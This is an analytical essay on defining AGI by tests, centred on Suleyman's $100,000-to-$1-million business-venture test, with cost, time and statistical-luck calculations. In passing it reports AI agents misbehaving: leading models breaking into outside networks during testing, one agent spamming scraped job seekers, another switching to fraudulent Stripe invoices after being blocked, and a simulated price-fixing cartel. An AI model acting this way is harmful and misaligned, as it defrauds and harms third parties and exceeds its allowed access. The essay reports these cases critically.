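# Defining AGI by a test: the business-venture test compared with imitation, work and ability tests

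## What it means to define AGI by a test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the phrase in 1997. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the laboratory DeepMind, coined it independently in the early 2000s, and his version caught on, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* Several of the largest AI companies now name AGI as their goal, and the term also appears in forecasts, contracts and court filings. People who use the term have never agreed on how many tasks the machine must master or which people it must match.

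Because of that gap, people can agree on what a system did and still disagree on whether it is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, launched on September 3, 2026, is a recent example. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. Forrester's analysts partly agreed in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. The AGI Society held that the published evidence did not yet support the claim, according to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, which attributes the disagreement to different criteria and test conditions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced that AGI had arrived but did not define it. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that such announcements confuse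 the debate and that Astra does not meet the conventional definitions.

The same pattern appeared before Astra, in 2023, when Microsoft researchers wrote that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that critics and defenders largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. More results of the same kind would not have settled that disagreement.

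### Replacing the question with a procedure

One solution is an operational definition, which specifies a concept by a procedure and a pass mark. The driving test is an everyday example. Few people could say exactly what makes someone fit to drive, and a licensing authority does not need to. It sends the candidate out on the road with an examiner and issues a licence to anyone who commits no serious fault and no more than a set number of minor ones. Two examiners who apply that rule will mostly agree, but they might not if each relied on their own opinion.

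In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of how well a machine would do in a game where an interrogator tries to tell hidden players apart. He declined to settle the original question by studying how people use the word "think", since that would reduce it to an opinion poll. Anyone can answer the new question by playing the game, but it remains open whether success in the game reflects what people cared about when they asked about thinking.

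Tests of AGI since Turing fall into four families. A machine passes an imitation test when judges cannot tell it from a person. Tests of cognitive abilities score a system on faculties such as reasoning, memory and learning, usually against human adults. Definitions based on paid work depend on how much of that work a system could do at least as well as people. OpenAI's Charter, for example, uses the phrase "most economically valuable work". Business-venture tests give an AI money and score it on what it earns by running a business. In the "modern Turing test" that DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023, the AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months.

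Some researchers think we shouldn't look for a single test of AGI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) instead weigh evidence at three levels, much as people judge one another. Johnson, in a University of California account of their article, describes the first level as adequate conversation and basic literacy, the second as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and the third as revolutionary discoveries that few humans ever make. Chen and colleagues hold that the leading language models have already reached the first two levels, and that this is enough. But each level is itself a test, and someone still has to decide which level is enough.

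### What to ask of any test

A test is sufficient for AGI if every system that passes it has general intelligence, and necessary if every system with general intelligence would pass it. A test can meet one condition without the other. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The foundation treats this benchmark as necessary but not sufficient in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games, but it declined to call Astra AGI after the model's near-perfect score because the games, unlike the world, have closed mechanics and fixed goals.

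A business test can fail as both a sufficient and a necessary condition for AGI. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang whether an AI could start and grow a technology company worth $1 billion. Huang answered that AGI in this sense already existed, adding that Fridman "didn't say forever". Kahn objects that building a successful business may not call on the whole range of human cognitive skills, so passing the test would not be sufficient. The test looks even worse as a necessary condition, because very few people have built a billion-dollar company, and that doesn't mean everyone else lacks general intelligence.

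Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. A driving test measures the ability to drive in town traffic in daylight fairly well, and the ability to drive on an icy motorway at night much less well. In AI, problems with validity often start when testers apply human tests to machines. Aguilera Briones argues that a century of work on human intelligence tests has made their procedures reproducible but has not shown that the same item measures the same property in a machine. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry, which they call external validity. Their example is the dispute over whether "language understanding" benchmarks measure understanding. They add that psychologists and neuroscientists still disagree on what intelligence is, which leaves the designer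 of an AGI test with no settled property to measure.

One success may be luck, so a good test also needs a pass rate, the share of independent attempts that meet the pass mark, and conditions that others can reproduce. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under one set of conditions and from 96.7% to 99.9% under another. Live Science reports that a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6% and the published version 99.9%. It also reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, blamed OpenAI's shifting figures on "benchmaxxing", the habit of rerunning an evaluation under slightly altered conditions in search of the highest number. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, at two different effort levels, which may explain the change. Even so, 99.9% is the best score from six settings, and an ordinary user may get a lower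 one.

The gap between the two sets of conditions came from the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. ARC Prize's standard harness let Astra carry forward notes it chose. The other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The harness matters for autonomy, meaning how much of the work and decisions a system handles without human help, because people can help by building things for the system in advance as well as by stepping in during the trial. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, allows general-purpose settings that every paying developer can use and forbids harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Others might set different rules. If a test doesn't specify how much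 help is allowed, whoever runs it decides, and that choice may determine the result.

Finally, a candidate may pass in a way the test's author did not intend. A learner driver, for example, can memorise the streets near the test centre. Live Science mentions several incidents in which leading AI models, faced with hard tasks during routine testing, broke into the networks of outside organisations. If a test specifies only the result, a system that achieves it this way would pass, so the author also has to specify which methods are allowed.

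### What a system can do, what it did, and what follows for the economy

People arguing about AGI often conflate three claims: that a system has some capability, that it did something in one trial, and that it has affected the economy. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

Success in one trial shows that a system can do the task, at least under those conditions and with that much help. Failure shows less, because a better prompt or harness might have drawn out the ability. Aguilera Briones notes that Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which grades systems by performance and breadth, warns that a system in use may perform below its theoretical level. According to Diario TI, when assessing Astra, the AGI Society separated the abilities it had measured from those for which it could find no comparable test, so that a missing test would not be mistaken for a proven inability.

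A machine's economic effect depends on prices, customers and law as much as on its capability. Live Science cites measurements by the firm Artificial Analysis showing that Astra costs about 75% more per task than OpenAI's previous model on general intelligence evaluations. That difference matters to an employer considering whether to automate a job, but not to a psychologist studying whether the system can reason. Aguilera Briones makes the general point that a system can displace workers because it is cheap and easy to copy, without matching human thought, and can match human thought in fields where no labour market exists. Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and their co-authors use separate terms for the two in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They reserve "AGI" for cognitive ability and call AI at the scale of the whole economy, including physical work, "Replacement AI".

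### A framework for scoring definitions

Aguilera Briones proposes a framework, DAF-AGI, for judging definitions of AGI. Its only purpose is to assess adjudication, meaning whether independent, competent people could use a definition to settle whether a given system qualifies. Each definition receives a rating of high, partial or low on each of five criteria. The framework gives no total score, because a sum would hide where the definitions differ.

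- Operationalizability is high if the definition states a test or threshold whose result others could reproduce, partial if some boundary that affects the verdict remains open, and low if nothing would count as failing.
- Generality is high if breadth is part of the definition, either through a list of domains that nobody can quietly change after seeing a system's results or through tasks for which the system had no preparation. It is low if the person making the claim may pick the tasks.
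- Explicitness on autonomy rewards a clear statement either way. A definition that requires independent goal-setting can score as high as one under which answering prompts is enough; silence scores low.
- The reference standard concerns the comparison. "Better than a human" earns a low mark until someone says which human and at what, because the median adult, the well-educated adult and the expert set different thresholds.
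- Procedural stability is high if revisions apply only to future results, leave a record and keep older results interpretable, and low if someone can move the threshold once the results are in.

| Type of definition | Scored example | Operational | General | Autonomy | Reference | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Composite of common claims | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
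| Economic substitution | OpenAI's Charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Graded capability | Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human ability profile | *A Definition of AGI* | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency of learning | ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth criterion is an unscored audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies a pass, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. A definition isn't false just because its author has a stake in the verdict, but that stake is relevant to whether the public should adopt the definition as a standard.

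Aguilera Briones applies the framework to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Under the performance definition, the claim can succeed if one accepts that the chosen tasks are broad enough. The ability-profile definition is much harder to satisfy, because a system must match a well-educated adult in all ten cognitive domains, and the systems of 2025 had severe deficits in long-term memory. Under the economic definition, the claim can't be settled without evidence that AI has replaced labour on a large scale. Comparison with a "well-educated adult" can therefore lead to opposite verdicts, and people who make the claim usually don't specify which definition they are using.

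These verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. The best competition entry on the previous ARC benchmark had reached 24% at that time, so Astra's later results would at least be a reason to reconsider the verdict on learning efficiency. The marks should also be treated with some caution, and the criteria are more useful as a checklist than as a ranking. One person chose the definitions, wrote the rules and did the scoring, and Aguilera Briones concedes that nobody has checked whether other evaluators would give the same marks. The set of definitions includes no imitation test or business-venture test. The five criteria also leave out construct validity, so a definition could score high on all of them and still measure the wrong thing.

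### Whether to keep the term at all

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. They argue that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, and that vague targets make for bad science because a claim of progress towards an undefined end is hard to refute. They also object to the word "general", counting eight senses of it in machine learning, from variety of tasks to performance that merely surprises people. They say researchers who rely on the word put off deciding which kind of generality is worth having. Definitions of intelligence, they add, contain value judgements presented as technical. In their view, money and prestige push researchers towards goals with little independent merit, including top benchmark scores and AGI defined by economic value. They also argue that most people have little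 say in choosing the goals, because computing is expensive and researchers habitually ignore other disciplines and the communities that AI affects.

They propose a larger number of specific goals, chosen by a wider group. They take seriously the reply that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems, and admit that they cannot rule it out. But they argue that people embrace AGI largely because they want one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many specific goals, and that there is now too much hype around the word for careful definitions to fix.

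Another reply is that some people cannot wait for researchers to agree. A forecaster who gives a year for AGI has to say what would count as AGI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists four targets in common use: doing most economically valuable work, matching an educated adult's cognition, pursuing complex goals independently, and automating AI research. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI includes the claim that GPT-4 had already reached a form of AGI, so a court has to find a definition. Aguilera Briones makes the general point that if a contractual right or a regulatory duty begins when AGI arrives, someone must be able to determine whether it has arrived.

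The reply shows that a threshold is needed, but the threshold need not be called AGI. A legislator can write a particular test into a law without using the term, which is close to the specificity that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend. Aguilera Briones accepts that research on dangerous capabilities proceeds without the label. The right threshold also depends on its use. A regulator who wants early warning can tolerate a test that sometimes passes a system too soon, but two companies with money at stake in the result cannot.

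## The business-venture test and its terms

Mustafa Suleyman meant his modern Turing test as a warning. In 2023, when he was chief executive of the start-up Inflection AI, he wrote that a pass would show that AI had entered a new phase, and that people should start preparing for it. He later took charge of Microsoft's AI division. He set out the test in *The Coming Wave*, a book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, and in a column for MIT Technology Review. *A new Turing Test should see if AI can make money*, published by the Australian Computer Society, quotes the instruction he would give the AI, which is to "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000.

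### Why Suleyman proposed it

Suleyman objected that a machine can win Turing's imitation game just by talking. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023) repeats his comment to Bloomberg that we learn nothing from a pass about what a system can do or understand, whether it has a complex inner monologue, or whether it can plan over long periods. His business test covers only part of that list. Running a business shows what a system can do and, if the venture lasts long enough, whether it can plan. Understanding is as hard to judge from sales records as from conversation, and an inner monologue is harder still. Suleyman seems to have accepted this, since ACS quotes him as writing that "we don't want to know whether the machine is intelligent as such", only whether it can have a meaningful effect on the world.

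Suleyman called what the test was meant to detect artificial capable intelligence, or ACI. Bloomberg's article, which Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* quotes, describes ACI as programs that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention. Suleyman thought that the technology industry focused too much on AGI, which he considered a distant possibility, and that ACI was a more achievable and meaningful short-term goal. He therefore did not offer the test as a definition of AGI, and a system could pass it without being AGI.

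Others soon treated it as one anyway. Fortune presented the test as a way to find out whether a machine is at least as intelligent as a human, and Gizmodo joked that the best way to tell if an AI is smart is to see whether it can get rich quick. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists ACI among the frameworks for defining AGI that it takes from a 2023 survey by Google DeepMind researchers.

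Suleyman chose a business over other long and difficult tasks because he believed that a vast range of business tasks require only a computer and that most of the world's economic output passes through screens an AI could use. He thought a system that could run one online venture could also sell, hire, lobby and plan for a large company once it had access to the company's records. The Language Log post objected that many intelligent and capable people would refuse to enter such a contest or would do badly in it, and that specialists in other fields could just as well define ACI by their own work, such as managing a lawsuit or designing, running and publishing a psychology experiment.

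Kenny Easwaran, commenting under the post, gave probably the best defence of using money. He read the proposal as a test of whether a system will make a big difference in the world by itself, and argued that anything that can reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million will soon have a lot of wealth and power. Winning a lawsuit doesn't have the same effect, because it does not pay for the next ten. But Easwaran's argument depends on the system succeeding reliably, and Suleyman's instruction requires only one success. Defending the test this way also means giving up any claim that it measures intelligence in general.

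Suleyman has since restated the test at least twice, with different pass marks. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he left out the figures. Loosley (2024), in *Mustafa Suleyman's AI predictions*, reproduces a Business Insider report in which Suleyman describes an AI that can act as an entrepreneur, project manager and inventor, and can market, manufacture and sell a product for profit. Under that wording, any profit would be enough. In January 2026 he restored the figures and added a legality condition. According to Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, Suleyman asked whether an agent could "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million. He also called ACI, which had started as an alternative to AGI, the next big milestone on the way to it. Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency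 Mission* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times interview from that February, attributes to him a separate definition of "professional-grade AGI", a system that can do most of what an ordinary professional does in a day.

### The task, step by step

Bloomberg's account has four steps: the AI researches an opportunity, generates blueprints for a product, finds a manufacturer on a site such as Alibaba, and writes a listing to sell the item on Amazon or Walmart.com. Suleyman's column adds logistics, contracts and marketing campaigns. A real shop also has to handle refunds and decide what to do with its takings, bringing the total to about ten steps.

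Market research means finding something that people want and cannot already buy easily, and the product idea follows from it. AI models have been able to produce plausible ideas since at least 2023. ACS describes how, in March of that year, the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4 a budget of $100 and the role of an entrepreneur. GPT-4 told him to buy a cheap domain name and set up a website about eco-friendly products that would earn commission from merchants. Current agents also run real businesses based on their ideas. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, has them compete for the highest profit in *Make Me a Million-Bench*. It lists 15 of these ventures, including one that sells same-day funeral programmes. Together the ventures had made 12 sales, and every venture was losing money. The sales figures don't show whether the ideas were bad or too few people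 heard of them.

To design the product, the agent must turn the idea into a specification that someone can build. Agents can already do this for software. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which an agent called Saul, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took over a small iPhone app. Saul impressed the testers with its engineering and made several legitimate improvements to the code. A physical product is harder. An agent can draw a part and specify its dimensions, but someone has to handle the sample to check, for example, whether the lid fits.

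Choosing a manufacturer requires searching, comparing prices and being wary of unfamiliar suppliers. Agents can search and send enquiries, but their judgement has been less dependable, at least in simulation. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a simulated vending business in which some suppliers try to exploit the agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, paid one supplier before receiving an order specification and then learned that the supplier had gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda at $2.40 each. Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.6 did much better in the same simulation, so newer models may be losing this weakness.

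The contract with the manufacturer has to specify quantities, delivery dates, when payment is due and who pays for defects. Language models can draft these terms and negotiate them by email, but a human or a company must be the party to the contract because an AI system is not a legal person.

Writing the listing is the easiest step. It takes competent copy, pictures and a price, and language models could write the copy in 2023. Recent agents have done worst at marketing. Saul spent most of its day looking for a distribution channel it could use, and the app went from 61 users to 66. A second trial, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer, 72 hours and an instruction to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News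 threads and sent them so much unwanted mail that a recipient complained in public. These agents could write and send advertisements, but they had no audience and no good way to get one in three days. A human founder starting from nothing might not have found an audience in that time either.

Sales and refunds require an agent to take payment, keep accounts and deal fairly with complaints. Agents have taken real money from customers in the Million-Bench ventures and office vending machines. Most of the evidence on refunds comes from simulations. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* notes that the simulation Futurism describes includes refund demands and failed deliveries. It also notes that even the top models earn a small fraction of the roughly $63,000 a year that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn.

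Reinvestment may be the most demanding step, because the agent has to spend money now for returns that come weeks later. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* covers CEO-Bench, in which researchers at Princeton University gave models a fictional software company with $1 million in the bank and 500 simulated days to run it. Costs were due immediately, but research projects took days or weeks to pay off, and the damage from mistakes often appeared much later. Most models went bankrupt, and a simple set of fixed rules with no AI beat nearly all of them.

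Suleyman's test also requires the agent to keep working for months. Almost every agent in the seven-model trial chose to sleep for most of its time, and one slept for more than 40 of its 72 hours. Current agents can attempt nearly all of the steps, but the trials give little evidence that they can combine them into a profitable business.

### How much people may help

Suleyman's column allows "minimal oversight". He later describes such an AI working inside a company, with a small team of human managers to "oversee, double-check, implement". Overseeing and double-checking are compatible with a test of the AI's ability, since a manager who approves a payment has not decided what to buy. "Implement" is less clear, because it could cover anything from carrying boxes to rewriting a failed advertising campaign.

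Charging the AI for human help would solve part of this problem. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the agents running the company's vending machines can ask staff for help with ordering and with physical tasks such as restocking, for a fee that appears in the accounts as a cost. Suleyman's test could work the same way, letting the AI hire a photographer or a lawyer out of its $100,000, as a human founder might. But if the AI hires a talented marketing director who makes all the decisions, the venture may do very well and show only that the AI can recruit.

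### Revenue, profit and time

"Make $1 million" has at least three meanings. It can mean $1 million in sales. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* takes it to mean $1 million in profit. Bloomberg's phrase, to turn the seed investment into $1 million, suggests a final bank balance of $1 million that includes the seed investment, so the gain is $900,000.

These readings of the instruction require very different amounts of sales. Suppose the AI sells a product for $40 and spends $32 per unit on production, shipping, advertising and the platform's commission. Sales of $1 million, or 25,000 units, would satisfy the easiest reading and leave a profit of $200,000. A gain of $900,000 would require sales of $4.5 million, and a profit of $1 million would require $5 million, five times as much as the easiest reading.

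Time makes a larger difference. Suppose also that the AI pays all its costs up front and puts everything it earns into the next batch. Each cycle turns $32 into $40, so it multiplies the cash by 40/32, or 1.25. After *n* cycles the balance is $100,000 × 1.25ⁿ, which reaches $1 million when

*n* = ln 10 / ln 1.25 ≈ 10.3.

If six weeks pass between paying the factory and receiving the customers' money, 10.3 cycles take about 62 weeks, or 14 months, which hardly anyone would call "a few months". On the sales reading, the same business passes in the fifth cycle, after 30 weeks, when its total sales exceed $1 million but it has only about $305,000 in the bank.

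The AI has time for about 4.3 cycles in six months, so it must multiply its cash by about 1.7 in each to have $1 million in the bank by the end. Costs therefore cannot exceed roughly $23.50 on a $40 sale, which is a net margin of about 41%. If "a few months" means three, the margin must be about 65%.

The result also depends on details that have little to do with the product. Each row of the table after the first changes one thing about the original business.

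| Change to the $40 product | Cash multiplied per cycle by | Cycles to tenfold | Time to tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 10.3 | 14 months |
| 5% of buyers get a refund and the goods are a total loss | 1.19 | 13.4 | 18 months |
| The factory waits for half of the total cost until the goods have sold | 1.50 | 5.7 | 8 months |
| A cycle takes three weeks | 1.25 | 10.3 | 7 months |
| Costs fall to $23.50 | 1.70 | 4.3 | 6 months |

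Payment terms matter almost as much as the margin. An AI can save about six months by persuading its suppliers to wait for half of their money, which is a good reason to count negotiation as a central step.

These figures all assume that customers keep buying at the same price. The original business sells 3,125 units in its first cycle but has to sell 25,000 in six weeks by the end, and advertising usually becomes less effective as a seller runs out of the most interested buyers. Tenfold growth is much easier from a small base. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into an average of just over $8,000 in the vending simulation, a sixteenfold gain over a simulated year, but one vending machine couldn't make use of $100,000 of stock.

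The deadline therefore changes what the test selects for. A competent AI retailer with an ordinary product and a healthy 20% margin would fail. To pass within six months, an AI needs an unusually profitable product, very fast turnover, generous credit or a sudden hit, which depends partly on luck. It could also avoid the problem by selling software, since another copy of an app costs almost nothing to make. "Retail web platform" does not clearly exclude software, but a test without a factory or a warehouse would leave out several of the abilities Suleyman wanted to see.

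Removing the deadline would be worse. Hackaday objected that a spreadsheet script that picked mutual funds could turn $100,000 into $1 million given enough time. At a steady return of 7% a year, it would take about 34 years. The question Suleyman asked in January 2026, as Agarwal reports it, doesn't mention a deadline, a product or a retail platform. Read literally, it would let that script pass, along with a system that made a single risky stock-market bet that happened to pay ten to one.

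### Other terms the wording leaves open

The result of a business-venture test depends partly on whether computing counts as an expense. Bottleneck Labs gave its seven agents $2,100 between them, and they used about $2,800 worth of model time while spending only $360 on real transactions. If they had paid for that time themselves, they would have been insolvent before selling anything. At the same rate, about $133 a day for each agent, a six-month venture would cost about $24,000 to run, close to a quarter of Suleyman's stake. Bottleneck Labs supplied Saul with unlimited tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for language models. Saul's account fell by $99.50, but the loss in the headline is $447, and the difference is presumably the cost of the model. A test of ability can leave computing out, but a test of economic impact has to include it, because a business that can't cover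 its running costs won't spread.

The instruction does not name an owner for the business. Banks, marketplaces and tax offices ask sellers to identify themselves, and an AI has no passport or company registration. Testers have so far lent their agents an identity. Saul, for example, started with a checking account, a virtual payment card, an email address and an app already on sale in Apple's store. This seems harmless as long as every candidate gets the same package. But a pass would not show that an AI could set up a business without a willing human owner, and that case matters most if the test is meant to serve as a warning.

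An existing brand or audience is a more serious kind of help. Saul inherited 61 users, too few to matter. A large AI company that announced the first product invented and sold entirely by its own model would get free publicity worldwide, and many people would buy the product out of curiosity. The sales would be real, but the AI would have done little to earn them. A stricter test would require the venture to trade under an unknown name and keep the AI's role secret until the end.

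The instruction also doesn't specify how many attempts are allowed. A developer with $5 million could start 50 ventures and report only the best, so the instruction would have to set the number in advance and require the developer to publish all the results.

Suleyman later added that the money must be made legally, which closes a real gap in the test. In the seven-model trial, an agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent invoices through the payment company Stripe instead, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. If the recipients had paid, the agent would have collected more than forty times its $300 stake, far more than the 2023 wording requires. The legality condition rules this out, but someone still has to decide what is legal, and under which country's law. Fraud is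 an easy case, but a price-fixing agreement between real shops might take a court years to resolve. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel while competing against other agents in a version of the vending simulation. Chargebacks and lawsuits can also arrive after the deadline, so a careful tester would wait some time after the last sale before giving a verdict.

### Suleyman's forecasts

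In June 2023 Suleyman expected AI to succeed within two years, but reports differ on what it would succeed at. Fortune and Bloomberg wrote that AI would pass the test, while The Decoder wrote that AI would create and sell products autonomously, which is easier and requires no particular sum of money. Both forecasts ran to the middle of 2025. That August, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, with paid human help, and sold other companies' goods. An AI was making the decisions in a real business, but it was far from inventing a product or earning a tenfold return. The forecast that AI would pass the test was therefore wrong, and the weaker forecast was at best half right. The Million-Bench ventures have since come closer to the weaker forecast, because their agents devise the products they sell,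 though they operate at a loss.

At Davos in January 2024, Suleyman said he was "pretty sure" that within five years, by January 2029, AI would be able to create and run a business, and that this ability would be widely available and very cheap, perhaps even in open-source models. Part of this has already happened. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Andon Labs went from one machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office to AI-run stores and cafes in about a year. If "run a business" means making the manager's decisions, AI reached that point well ahead of time. The recent trials count against the forecast so far if the phrase also includes Suleyman's own condition of inventing a product and selling it for profit, but more than two years remain.

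He has also repeated the original forecast. According to notes on the podcast episode *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), he expected in December 2025 that agents would pass within two years. A reader of Language Log had joked in 2023 that the intelligence Suleyman was looking for would always be two years away. In February 2026, according to Stellar Moments, Suleyman told the Financial Times that models would satisfy the test that year.

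Less than three months of 2026 remain. The Bottleneck Labs trials are weak evidence against him, since they lasted only one to three days and used a few hundred dollars. An agent with $100,000 and half a year could buy advertising, order samples and recover from mistakes. Still, an AI that is about to turn a large sum into ten times as much should probably be able to make some profit from a small one, and neither those agents nor the 15 Million-Bench ventures had done so. If a company announces a pass before the end of the year, the first dispute will probably be over whether it counted sales or money in the bank. A million dollars in sales of the $40 product would leave the AI $700,000 short of a million dollars in the bank.

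## What a profit or a loss would show

Suppose an AI ends its venture with an undisputed $1 million in the bank. It may be very good at business, or it may have taken a wild risk and been lucky. Statisticians compare such explanations with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. If capable systems pass the test ten times as often as incapable ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of capability.

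### How far luck can go

Imagine an AI with no business sense that takes its $100,000 to a casino with fair odds, where every bet is worth on average what it costs. The AI cannot borrow. However it bets, its average final balance stays at $100,000, and no balance can fall below zero. If it reaches $1 million with probability *p*, those successes alone contribute at least *p* × $1,000,000 to the average. So

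*p* × $1,000,000 ≤ $100,000, which means *p* ≤ 1/10.

This is a case of Markov's inequality. The AI can reach the limit with a single bet, by staking everything on an event that has a one-in-ten chance and pays ten times the stake.

More time doesn't help either. *E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) treats a bettor's wealth as a measure of evidence and relies on Ville's inequality, a stronger result from 1939. By this inequality, a gambler making fair bets has at most a 1/10 chance of ever reaching ten times the starting capital, however long the game lasts. Shares are slightly better than fair bets because they tend to rise. At 7% a year, the average balance after six months would be about $103,400, which raises the limit only to 10.3%.

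Borrowing makes a larger difference. If the AI borrowed another $100,000, it could place $200,000 on a fair bet that pays $1.1 million and wins two times in eleven. A win would leave it with $1 million after repaying the loan, so its chance of passing would be 18%. If it lost, the lender would share the loss. *Testing by betting while borrowing and bargaining* (Wang, Koolen and Ramdas, 2024) works out how much to raise the required balance when a bettor borrows. Under one of its rules, a bettor who doubles the first stake with borrowed money must reach twice the usual balance, before repayment, to provide the same evidence. A shop often borrows by paying its suppliers late, so a tester should at least subtract unpaid invoices from the balance.

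A perfect AI would pass every time, and a gambler who plays for the target at fair odds passes one time in ten. One pass therefore favours skill over gambling by a likelihood ratio of at most 10. Three independent passes, each with a fresh $100,000, raise the maximum to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. If skilled systems pass only half the time, the ratio for a single pass falls to 5. If they pass only 5% of the time, the gambler passes twice as often, and a pass would be evidence of gambling.

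Ruling out luck doesn't establish skill. Chugg and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which two researchers ran compression programs such as zip on the output of standard random number generators. The output shrank substantially, which is strong evidence that the numbers were not really random, but not that zip describes how the generators work. Similarly, a tenfold return counts against fair gambling but doesn't show whether the AI succeeded through good judgement, fraud, a famous name or a helpful member of staff.

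The limit of 1/10 applies to a single attempt. If twenty unskilled gamblers each start with $100,000 and each has a 1/10 chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If a developer ran all twenty and published only the winner, the result would not be evidence of skill. A lack of announced passes also doesn't prove that there have been none, because whoever passes may keep it secret. One reader of Language Log remarked in 2023 that anyone who solved Suleyman's test would be stupid to release the solution.

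### Luck without a casino

A tester can forbid casinos, lotteries and shares, but launching a new product is also a bet, because nobody knows in advance how many people will want it. Another reader of Language Log cited fashion and gag gifts, where almost everything fails but one hit can make a huge amount of money. He asked how many failed products the AI would be allowed before and after a "one-hit wonder".

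The casino argument also applies here. If a venture's average final balance is *m* times its stake, its chance of a tenfold return is at most *m*/10. Suppose an AI with no commercial judgement orders novelty goods at random and loses half its money on average. Then *m* is 0.5, and the AI could still pass up to 5% of the time if it put everything into long shots. An auditor could hardly call this gambling, since the AI is buying and selling stock, as the test requires.

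The pass mark makes risky plans more attractive, because an AI that finishes with $900,000 fails just like one that finishes with nothing. Suppose one plan is certain to double the money, while another has a one-in-ten chance of reaching $1 million and otherwise loses everything. The safe plan is worth twice as much on average, but it never passes. An AI that understood the rules and wanted to pass would therefore choose the risky plan, even though it is the worse business.

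### What a failure shows

Suppose a capable system passes 5% of the time and an incapable one 0.5%. An observer who starts with even odds that a system is capable should revise those odds as follows.

| Result | Probability if capable | Probability if incapable | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is capable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 91% |
| One failure | 95% | 99.5% | 0.95 | 49% |
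| Ten failures in a row | 60% | 95% | 0.63 | 39% |
| Sixty failures in a row | 4.6% | 74% | 0.06 | 6% |
| Fifty attempts with at least one pass, number of passes unknown | 92% | 22% | 4.2 | 81% |

A single failure is almost no evidence against capability, since nearly every system fails whether it is capable or not. It takes about sixty failures in a row, and $6 million in stakes, to make capability implausible. Chugg and colleagues point out that a bettor who risks nothing will never get rich, however wrong the odds are, so a small balance need not show that the odds were fair. Similarly, an AI that left its $100,000 in a current account would fail every time, however capable it was.

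A sceptic who started with a 1% chance that the system was capable would raise that only to 9% after a pass. The result also depends heavily on the assumed 0.5% pass rate for incapable systems. If they bet on random novelties and pass 5% of the time, as the previous calculation allows, they pass as often as capable ones, and the test gives no evidence of whether a system is capable.

### How often people manage it

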